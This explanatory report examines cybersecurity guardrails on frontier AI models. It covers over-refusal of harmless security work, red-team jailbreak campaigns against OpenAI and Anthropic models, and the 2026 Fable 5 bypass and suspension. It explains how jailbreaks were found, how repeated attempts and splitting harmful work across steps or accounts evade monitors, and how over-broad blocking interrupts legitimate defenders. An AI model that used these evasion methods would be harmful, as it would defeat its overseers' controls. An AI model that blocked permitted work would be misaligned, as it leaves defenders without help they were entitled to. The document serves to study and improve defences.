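CyberSecEval 2, an earlier set of cybersecurity tests from Meta, introduced a "false refusal rate", the share of harmless requests that a model declines because they resemble harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* contrasts CyberSecEval 2's synthetic requests with the real ones from the student competition. It also mentions two broader tests. OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS also measures resistance to jailbreaks. Measuring both matters because a developer can improve one score by sacrificing the other.

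These tests date from 2024 and 2025 and are a poor guide to the systems on sale now. Many examine a model by itself. A test of Fable 5 would have to include its classifiers, run through the same service that customers use, and count a switch to Opus as a block even though the user receives an answer. It would also need long programming sessions, because a classifier has fewer chances to make mistakes on short questions.

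For current models, the main evidence comes from the companies that develop them. Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interruptions on average with Fable 5.1, partly because of the looser rule on vulnerability searches. At that rate, a programmer who used to be interrupted five times in a working day would now be interrupted about twice.

There is less reason to think that Fable 5.2 improved much further. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the same warning for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which is that the models can help with routine security tasks but users "should expect high fallback rates". The company describes the blocks as "intentionally broad" and says it is trying to make them more precise. The warning covers blocks on offensive techniques as well as mistaken blocks, so it doesn't measure false positives. But Anthropic would probably not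 have worded it this way if it had largely solved the problem for ordinary developers.

Users who don't need Fable's extra ability may run into the safeguards less often with the Opus models. Anthropic says that most requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 will not trigger a fallback, and that the safeguards affect only a narrow set of higher-risk requests. This is weak evidence that a security team would see few fallbacks, because "most requests" includes requests unrelated to security, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets.

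Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests and released the update on its own platforms on August 6. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, but flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to the older Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless request is flagged by mistake gets an answer from an older model than a biologist would. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks so that it can narrow the safeguards, but it has to use those reports without making the classifier let through attackers who describe their work in the same terms.

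## How well the guardrails stop determined misuse

A guardrail that performs well on ordinary traffic may still fail against an attacker who studies it. A programmer whose request is wrongly blocked usually gives up or rewords it once, while an attacker can keep trying for days and reuse whatever works.

How reliable the guardrails are depends on the standard. The strictest standard is that no harmful request ever gets through, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to meet it. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A weaker standard allows narrow jailbreaks but not universal ones. OpenAI doesn't promise that either, since it expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model based on deep learning.

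The most lenient standard requires only that bypasses take so much effort to find, and lead to detection so quickly, that few attackers gain much from them. OpenAI relied on this standard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The company accepted that its testers might have missed universal jailbreaks, but argued that these would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public.

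### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

A serious attack with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's costs rise exponentially. The company therefore worries less about bypasses that work on a single task.

Suppose a jailbreak tailored to each step works 90% of the time, and an attack has 50 steps. The chance of completing all 50 steps without a block is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak that works on every step removes this obstacle.

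However, the effort grows exponentially only if one block ruins the whole attempt. An attacker who can repeat a blocked step would need only about 56 tries on average to complete the 50 steps. Narrow jailbreaks therefore require a lot of effort mainly when a block has consequences, such as a lost session or a suspended account.

### The tests of GPT-5.3-Codex

Before releasing the model, OpenAI had red-teamers spend 3,526 hours attacking the reasoning monitor. They worked with earlier models that had the monitor attached.

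In one campaign, testers received six sample requests that the monitor should block and looked for techniques that would work on all of them. In 1,375 hours they made 21 submissions, including six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones that worked on at least four of the six requests. That is an average of one complete universal jailbreak per 229 hours, but OpenAI noticed, anecdotally, that more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent more time and reported no universal jailbreaks. A capable attacker might therefore need far less than 229 hours, and a novice might never succeed.

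In the other campaign, red-teamers looked for individual prompts and answers that broke OpenAI's policy without triggering a block. They spent 2,151 hours and filed 279 reports. OpenAI counted a report only if two expert labellers agreed with it, which left 132 confirmed false negatives, or one for every 16 hours of work. This figure can't be used to calculate a miss rate because OpenAI did not publish how many harmful requests the monitor blocked, but it does show that the misses went beyond a few odd cases.

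OpenAI concluded that the monitor "still requires iterative hardening", but it did not delay the launch. It pointed to the effort the testers had needed and to the other safeguards around the monitor. It had also changed the monitor's configuration several times during testing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor switched on. In about 10 hours of manual work, its testers developed a single-message universal jailbreak that scored 0.778 pass@200 on a set of prohibited requests supplied by OpenAI.

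Pass@200 is the share of requests for which at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, then for k attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A score of 0.778 with 200 attempts corresponds to a per-attempt success rate of about 0.75%, or one success in 133 attempts. But the score would be the same if the jailbreak worked every time on 77.8% of the requests and never on the rest. In the first case, an attacker would usually be blocked many times before succeeding, and each block could count against the account. In the second, most requests would succeed at once and give the defender few warnings. OpenAI says the jailbreak involved retries, which suggests it did not always work immediately, but does not say how many it usually took.

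### What testers found in later models

The institute's testers also broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak produced in its own external testing campaigns.

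The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then repaired the system. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its full ability while jailbroken. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

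These testers were unusually skilled, and unlike an attacker, they could read the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. The times of ten hours, six hours and "within hours" therefore don't show how long a criminal would need. Nor do they show that the safeguards became weaker, because the testers' access and experience also changed between tests. The tests do show that GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and the tested versions of GPT-5.6 all failed the standard of having no universal jailbreak.

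OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. For GPT-5.6, the search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. This shows that OpenAI could fix a known weakness, but the final result applies only to that attack, and the next weakness might be just as serious.

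GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists known attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), compared with 59.0% (53.9–64.1%) for Sol, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of attacks that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

Part of that gap comes from how OpenAI built the test. The prompts came from other AI models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those older models were bound to do badly. OpenAI also trained Astra against some of the same attackers. To check that Astra could resist unfamiliar attackers too, OpenAI took half the prompts from one it had kept out of training. OpenAI also reports an improvement against attackers that adapt over several turns, in a test the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

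Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids while preserving the model's ability to do the work. The result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that unlocked little or made the model much less capable. OpenAI's internal searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. The search was easier for its staff because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal policies. OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no round with the UK institute, whose testers had broken the safeguards on the earlier models. Astra may well be much harder to jailbreak, but the evidence would be stronger if those testers had tried.

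On June 30, 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though expert researchers were still trying. It also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders had had little time to look for a jailbreak, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days in June before Anthropic suspended access. This result is also hard to compare with the UK institute's results on OpenAI's models, because Anthropic did not say how many hours the researchers spent or what access they had.

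*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a later outside study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study used four families of attack and 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, making hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five AI judges confirmed it, which is a demanding check against false alarms. Because the study covers many kinds of harm besides cybersecurity, the success rate for cyber requests could be much higher or lower than the overall rate. Automated attacks may also miss what a skilled person would find in a day.

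### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

The table shows why these figures can't be used to rank the guardrails.

| Test | What the testers attacked | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, first campaign | Mainly the monitor | 6 complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, UK institute | Model and monitor | 77.8% of requests answered within 200 attempts |
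| GPT-5.6, monitor evaluation | Monitoring system alone | 80.6% of harmful cyber examples flagged |
| GPT-5.6, automated search | Model and safeguards | 10.0% of tasks solved with one jailbreak, later 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed prompts | Model alone | 91.5% of jailbreak prompts refused |

The 80.6% for GPT-5.6 and the 91.5% for Astra measure different layers of protection. An attacker has to get past both the model and the monitor, but the two figures can't be combined into an overall rate of attacks stopped because they come from different models and different sets of prompts.

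The same system can score differently depending on how attempts are counted. In the simplest reading of the UK institute's result, each attempt had a 0.75% chance of success. A developer could accurately report that the system blocks 99.25% of attempts, and a tester who allows repeated attempts at each request could accurately report that the attack works on 77.8% of requests. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals on each independent attempt, 26 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, unless another safeguard intervened.

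The choice of prompts matters just as much. A test built from attacks that beat older models favours the newest model, which its developer may have trained on similar attacks. The test also becomes easier over time as developers fix the weaknesses it exploits. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on the same test, so comparing their results gives useful evidence of improvement, which comparing Astra's refusal rate with a statement about Fable 5 does not.

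### Rating a bypass by what it yields

Even a perfect count of jailbreaks would be a poor measure of danger, because bypasses vary in severity. One might produce an explanation found in any textbook, while another might produce a working exploit for a flaw nobody else knows about. A count also makes cautious developers look worse, because a guardrail with a wide safety margin blocks many nearly harmless requests. There are then more ways to bypass it, most of which give an attacker nothing of value.

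Anthropic proposed an alternative in its guide to Fable 5's safeguards, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each step up to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
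- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or offensive tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

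The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher but not lower. The assessor might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if a weakness will take a long time to fix.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational, however broad or easy to use it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

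The harm from a missed request depends on what the model adds, as in the threshold calculation. So a developer can confirm that a bypass worked and still consider it minor, as Anthropic did with a report on Fable 5 from Amazon researchers in June.

The scale's weak point is that someone has to judge the capability gain. That requires knowing what other models and tools can do, which changes every month. A developer rating its own product also has a reason to conclude that competing models could have done the same. Testing the same task on several named models makes the judgement easier to check, though it gives little evidence about tasks that nobody thought to test. Discoverability is also uncertain, because a technique that one researcher keeps secret may be obvious to another. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, invites criticism of it, and lets outside researchers submit possible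 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. It wrote in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, and its criteria for Astra already included how useful the jailbroken model remained. The companies' results would be easier to compare if they adopted one scale and let outsiders assign the ratings.

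### Harm split into harmless steps

An attacker can get past the guardrails without a jailbreak by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and lists it as a remaining, under-studied risk of GPT-5.3-Codex. Because none of the steps goes beyond low-risk dual use, even a classifier that applied the policy perfectly would allow every request.

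The standard example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a 2025 espionage campaign whose operators used its Claude model. Linder and colleagues cite it as evidence that many requests, each contributing little, can add up to a powerful attack. The operators also concealed their intentions and used the model over a long period, so splitting the work into small requests was only part of the problem. The researchers conclude that developers also need controls that assess prompts together.

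Determined misuse is hard to stop because most of the fast checks have to decide whether to allow one message or answer at a time. OpenAI's study of serious attacks found that risk is best assessed over a whole operation or campaign rather than a single action.

Looking at an account's requests together can justify a closer look at the account when no single request would. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as everyone else. One such request raises the odds that the account is an attacker's from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which is hardly worth noticing. If ten different requests each double the odds, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance that the account is an attacker's reaches about 9%.

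The method fails when an attacker uses several accounts. In the same calculation, if the attacker spreads the ten requests evenly over five accounts, each account has two requests and its odds rise only to about 4 in 10,000. The monitor has to link the accounts to see the full pattern. OpenAI acknowledges that identity checks can fail and that banned users may return under new names.

The calculation also treats each request as independent evidence. Legitimate projects produce series of related requests too, so the real evidence would be weaker than calculated.

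Decomposition requires the attacker to plan the project, recognise which pieces are needed, and notice when an answer is wrong. A novice who could do all that would need the model less, so the tactic is most useful to skilled groups, which are also the ones most able to cause serious damage. An attacker might use an open-weight model for the planning, but that model would have to be good enough to plan an attack it could not carry out alone.

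OpenAI gives Astra's monitors a wider view only of accounts it already considers risky, and a careful attacker will avoid looking risky. Extending that view to all accounts would catch more attackers but require storing and analysing far more of what ordinary users do.

### Whether any filter can recognise harm

The other limit is mathematical. Amer and colleagues' proof concerned rules that no procedure can always apply correctly, even with unlimited time. Separate research covers what a filter can recognise in limited time.

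*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) proves that, for some language models, an attacker can easily construct prompts that draw out harmful behaviour but that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. It also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's outputs would take an impractical amount of computation. Looser forms of protection also face computational barriers.

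The prompt theorem proves that such models exist, but not that every model on sale is one of them. It covers only efficient filters, which use a limited amount of computation, so it does not rule out a filter that can compute for as long as it needs. Companies do want efficient filters, though, because they have to check every message quickly and cheaply. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not estimate how many real attackers could construct such prompts or how often a good classifier would fail in ordinary use.

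Adding more filters of the same kind would not overcome the limit set by the theorem, because a prompt that no efficient filter can distinguish from a harmless one would get past all of them combined. Adding layers of a different kind is more useful.

Ball concludes that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, particularly if they have access only to its inputs and outputs. Neither refusal training nor the activation classifiers that OpenAI uses on Astra are outside filters. With refusal training, the model itself judges the request, using all the ability it uses to understand it, and activation classifiers read the model's activations. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the methods OpenAI has moved toward, but it doesn't prove that they succeed. The jailbreaks found in GPT-5.6, which also had activation classifiers, show that they can fail.

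Account monitoring doesn't have to produce a quick answer. A reviewer can spend hours on a suspicious account, combine many conversations and use outside evidence, such as a victim's report. Monitoring also has many chances to catch an attacker who needs repeated sessions. If each session with a successful jailbreak had a 5% chance of being noticed later, an attacker who needed only one session would usually escape, but one who needed 50 would have a 92% chance of being noticed at least once.

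Detection also has to come in time. Suspending an account stops a long campaign, but it doesn't take back an exploit the attacker has already saved. The practical standard is therefore easiest to meet against attacks that need the model's help for weeks and hardest to meet when a single answer is enough. The published jailbreak tests measure how long experts take to get past the model and its classifiers, but not how soon account monitoring would have stopped a real attacker using the same jailbreak. The companies' case for release depends most on that second figure.

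## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, when the US government acted on a report that researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity guardrails. The model returned 19 days later with a stricter guardrail that interrupted ordinary programming more often.

In its launch post on June 9, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives later. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that by June 10, security researchers were complaining that the guardrails blocked too much. By Friday, the government was objecting that they blocked too little.

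### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way around some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, but stressed that the cyber abilities of every company's leading models worried him. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to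 Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat. Officials described a 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) calls that effort "frantic". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model.

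At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). US export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

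Companies that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software therefore also lost access to it under the order. Mythos 5 had no comparable guardrails to bypass.

### What the bypass obtained

Anthropic shared Amazon's report privately with Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Her account, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, says the researchers tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but it revealed flaws when the researchers gave it a different, ordinary-looking task. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs.

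Anthropic says the results were a number of identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The two accounts are compatible, because a script can test a repair by attempting the attack the repair should stop.

Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that some, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who used the bypass on this code would therefore have gained only what other models could already provide.

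The comparison is weaker evidence of what the bypass might have obtained from harder code. If a small model can match every result in a test, the test can't show whether the bypass gave access to modest help or to Fable 5's full ability. That would require a trial on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's post does not report one. A classifier that misses a request about simple code might also miss the same request about a browser, because both requests can use the same wording.

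### How serious was the failure?

The government argued that the guardrails had made the public release acceptable, and that they had failed. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made this argument publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the guardrails separated a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that a bypass enabling people to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He also said the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls.

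Officials have published little evidence for this reading. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that they checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he placed responsibility for assessing models with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers thought highly of both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had supposedly failed.

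Four members of Congress from both parties had already written to the department to ask whether the worrying ability was unique to one model, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The bypass may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. A source quoted by the news outlet Semafor said the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their conversations about the bypass. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how governments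 respond to a bypass alone than the sequence of events suggests.

Anthropic regards the bypass as a minor intrusion into its safety margin. Most of what the researchers obtained fits this description, because the company's later guide treats finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk dual use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling a model over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied across the industry.

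The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use in the same guide and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It makes no exception for exploits that a weaker model could write. The guardrail apparently let through at least one answer that Anthropic meant to block, even if that answer gave an attacker no advantage.

Moussouris considers the behaviour ordinary defensive work, not a bypass, and wrote that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software. Willison (2026) agreed, calling security flaws the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Moussouris is not neutral, since Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and she had spent years negotiating looser export controls on security work. But she had read the report, and she serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce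 Department.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that other models could perform similar code reviews and that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and building exploits, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Moussouris signed the letter, but the other signers had not read Amazon's report, so their support is better evidence about other models than about the bypass. The claim that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

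Amazon has said little about how serious it considered the finding. While the model was offline, a spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks. When Fable 5 returned, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the guardrails' most important aim was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She credited Amazon's testers with helping to improve the guardrails but did not say that the original version had failed by this standard, and finding known flaws in open-source code does not seem to qualify as deep research.

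### The replacement classifier and its price

The government allowed Mythos 5, the less guarded model, to return first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply it to a list of named organisations. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Officials seem to have found it easier to approve a list of known users than a filter on a model available to everyone.

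By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may provide information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. During the talks, the press had reported that officials were demanding guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. The government eventually accepted less, though Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded it. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

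The 99% figure covers one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which affects people who were not using the technique. Anthropic did not say how much more often. If, hypothetically, programmers sent 10 million requests a day to Fable 5 and the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, they would face 10,000 extra interruptions a day.

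It is unclear what programmers got in return. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Opus may refuse, but if it answers, the attacker still learns about the same flaws. The new classifier prevents harm mainly if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Opus could not find, which Anthropic did not test in its comparison.

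Moussouris had predicted that a fix would hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, because routine coding and debugging "is the daily work of defense". Anthropic acknowledges in its own announcement that she was right about the effect on defenders, but she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the specific technique.

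### Why a visible bypass encourages wider blocking

A developer that fears a suspension has a reason to block requests even when answering them would do no harm. The earlier rule for setting a cut-off weighed B, the cost of a wrong block, against H, the harm from a missed request. A developer in Anthropic's position also has to consider R, the loss it expects if someone exposes the miss and the government halts the product. If p is the chance that a request is one the policy forbids, the developer does best for itself by blocking when

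p > B / (B + H + R)

Suppose that a suspension would cost $500 million and that one in every million missed requests leads to a suspension. R is then $500 per miss. With B at $12.50, as in the earlier example, the cut-offs are as follows.

| Harm from a missed request | No risk of suspension | Expected suspension cost of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never block | Block above 2.4% |
| $12,500 | Block above 0.100% | Block above 0.096% |

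The threat of suspension hardly changes how the developer treats dangerous requests, because the developer already blocks nearly all of them. The threat has a large effect on requests that would give an attacker nothing new. The developer would otherwise have no reason to block these, but under the threat it blocks even requests that are more than 97% likely to comply with its policy.

The developer may also undercount B, because a programmer who loses ten minutes bears most of that loss, while the developer itself loses revenue during a suspension.

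Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for this mechanism. The company said the bypass "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work", then trained a classifier to block it. Moussouris believes every American developer now faces the same pressure. Kessler gave them some reason to feel it when he told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A person familiar with the episode told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

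The pressure's effect on other companies' guardrails is harder to show. OpenAI restricted its default cyber help further in September, but GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated Critical, which would justify tighter limits even without the pressure. An administration official told Axios that models below Mythos's level were not considered national security threats, so the pressure should be strongest on the most capable models. Anthropic itself had chosen an unusually wide margin before the government intervened.

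Customers, however, want fewer interruptions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with Amazon and others could also help, but only if governments agree to leave low-rated bypasses to the developer. Otherwise a developer could still have to withdraw its product after proving that a bypass was harmless.

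### How the block has changed since July

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it would refine the new classifiers over the following weeks. The first large improvement was for biology users, with Anthropic reporting that retraining the biology classifier in August had reduced fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

The main change for cybersecurity came in September with Fable 5.1, which lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still restricts exploit development. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 over a technique that made it identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic's decision to offer that kind of help openly, in a model that is better at cybersecurity than Fable 5, makes it harder to argue that the earlier block on finding simple flaws was necessary for safety.

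Anthropic says in Fable 5.1's system card that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did "at launch", despite a wider safety margin. If "at launch" means June 9, Fable 5.1 interrupts less harmless work than Fable 5 did even before the replacement classifier. If it means the July return, some of the improvement only reverses the increase in false positives from that classifier. Either way, the guardrails are still broad, including those on Fable 5.2.

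## Lifting the block for verified users

The text of a request can't show who sent it or whether they have permission to test the system. A developer can try to get those facts from other sources before the work begins. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the company created its access programme because security requests are ambiguous. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model.

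Verification changes the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose one in 500 cybersecurity requests from the public is harmful, and a check admits 90% of honest applicants but only 2% of attackers. If both groups apply and use the model at the same rates, about one in 22,500 requests from verified users is harmful, or 0.004%. A developer who considers a missed harm 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block would block requests with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the developer knew only that a request concerned security, they would block it if it came from the public but answer it if it came from a verified user.

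The same check would not be enough for more dangerous help. If a missed harm were 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off would be 0.001%, and the developer would have to block verified users too or check them more strictly. This is a reason to have several levels of access. Verification also helps less if attackers are more eager to apply than defenders, many of whom won't want to fill in forms.

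### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme as a pilot in February 2026 and aimed for very few users to need it. In April, the company announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of that model's successor in May. The company now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two levels.

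| Access | Who can apply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Secure coding, code review and patching, with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialised cyber models, for penetration testing and exploit development |

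An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before verifying their identity, the applicant must turn on stronger account security, which disables passwords and codes sent by text message, and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present. OpenAI reviews the result and may still reject the applicant.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. They submit a form describing their work, and the identity-checking company Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks and decides which level to approve. For Red, the organisation must also enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through one system it controls. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires separate approval and by default accepts API requests only from listed network addresses.

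Approval for Blue affects fewer models than its description suggests. As of early December, it reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Sol and both versions of Astra keep their standard safeguards. A verified malware analyst therefore has to choose between a newer model and fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to extend the reductions on Astra to Blue users.

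Users at both levels may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not exceed that permission or use the access maliciously. Customers can't resell the access or build it into a product, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for services offered to outsiders.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to the selected members of Project Glasswing rather than taking open applications. When it announced an expansion in June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. In the meantime, it planned to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

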